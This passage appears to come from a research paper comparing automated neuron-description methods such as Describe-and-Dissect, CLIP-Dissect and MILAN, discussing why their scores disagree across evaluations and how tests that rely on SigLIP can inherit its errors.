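Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC but the second-highest correlation. The bug in its code for transformers can't explain this, because the same thing happened on the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its long descriptions may be hard to draw but still fit the right photographs.

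Two studies can get different scores from nominally the same test. For the last block of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, *LINE* reports a correlation of 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.066 for Describe-and-Dissect. The automatic screening for the crowdsourced study gave 0.190 and 0.153, which are higher and rank the two methods in the opposite order. The studies used different samples of units and different language models for Describe-and-Dissect, and may have converted SigLIP's output differently. Scores from separate papers are therefore not comparable without a shared implementation.

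The tests agree better about MILAN, which came last in the SigLIP screening and did badly on CoSy.

A test that relies on another model can inherit that model's errors, as the labelling methods do. The crowdsourced study used SigLIP to help choose the methods, the images and, in half of the results, the final labels. The weighting corrects for the choice of images on average, but only the votes of two raters correct for errors in SigLIP's estimate of π.

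Researchers can check descriptions of output units without such a model, because people have labelled the images by class. But output units are an easy case, and a test that works for them may fail for a hidden unit that responds to several unrelated things.
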